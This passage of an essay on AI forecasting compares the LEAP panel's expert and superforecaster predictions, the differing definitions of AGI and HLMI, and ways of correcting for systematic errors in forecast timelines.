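The ranking of the groups isn't fixed either. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The median expert also predicted that AI would reach the same success rate on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview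 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The same wave produced the panel's forecast for AGI, whose median date of 2050 applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
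- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the institute's announcement instead describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person alive is much harder than beating someone in the top tenth, so a reader who sees only the footnote will think the forecast is about a more distant milestone.

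By the main definition, AGI looks considerably easier than HLMI, which includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. Yet the panel's 50% date for AGI is some time after 2050, while the 2023 respondents gave 2047 for HLMI. The two groups contain different people, and waiting for a majority of experts to agree could add years. Still, anyone who quotes "2050" and "2047" as estimates of the same thing is treating two different milestones as one, and the harder milestone has the earlier date.

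### Correcting for a shared error

Forecasts can still be useful when they all share the same error. If a station clock is always ten minutes slow, passengers can catch their trains by adding ten minutes. Similarly, an observer can correct AI experts' predicted dates if they are always too late by a known amount, by subtracting that amount.

It is hard to tell whether the error is a fixed number of years or a fixed proportion of the predicted time. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026 it had scored 94%, nearly reaching the predicted score more than three years early, in about a quarter of the predicted time. This result fits both kinds of error equally well, but they lead to very different corrections to the median forecast of HLMI in twenty years. If the error is a fixed number of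 years, we subtract three and get 17 years. If it is a fixed proportion, we divide by four and get 5.

The error might not last, either. Todd blames two mistakes for the slow forecasts. One was assuming that progress, which sped up in 2024, might return to its earlier rate. The other was failing to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate. An observer who kept moving Todd's dates earlier would have overcorrected.

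The past eighteen months of forecasts also provide less evidence than the number of misses suggests. They are closer to one test than to a dozen, because scores in mathematics and programming rose together, probably for many of the same reasons. A forecaster who misjudged the general trend would have gotten most of the scores wrong at once.

Short-range results also can't separate forecasters who disagree only about the long run. Two researchers might both give HLMI a 2% chance within three years, while one gives it 90% within forty years and the other 20%. If three years pass without HLMI, they get the same score. Benchmarks help only if progress on them is a sign of progress towards HLMI, and that is often what the two researchers disagree about. AI went quickly from solving hard problems with known answers to having new mathematical ideas, though Todd had expected a larger gap between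 the two. That doesn't mean it will go from proving theorems to rewiring a house as quickly.

The LEAP panel offers a partial way around this, because the same people answer both short-range and long-range questions. In a few years, anyone with the data could check whether the panelists who best predicted the 2026 benchmarks had also given earlier dates for AGI. If they had, that would be only a modest reason to move the panel's date somewhat earlier, because being right about next year's software doesn't guarantee good judgement about the 2050s.
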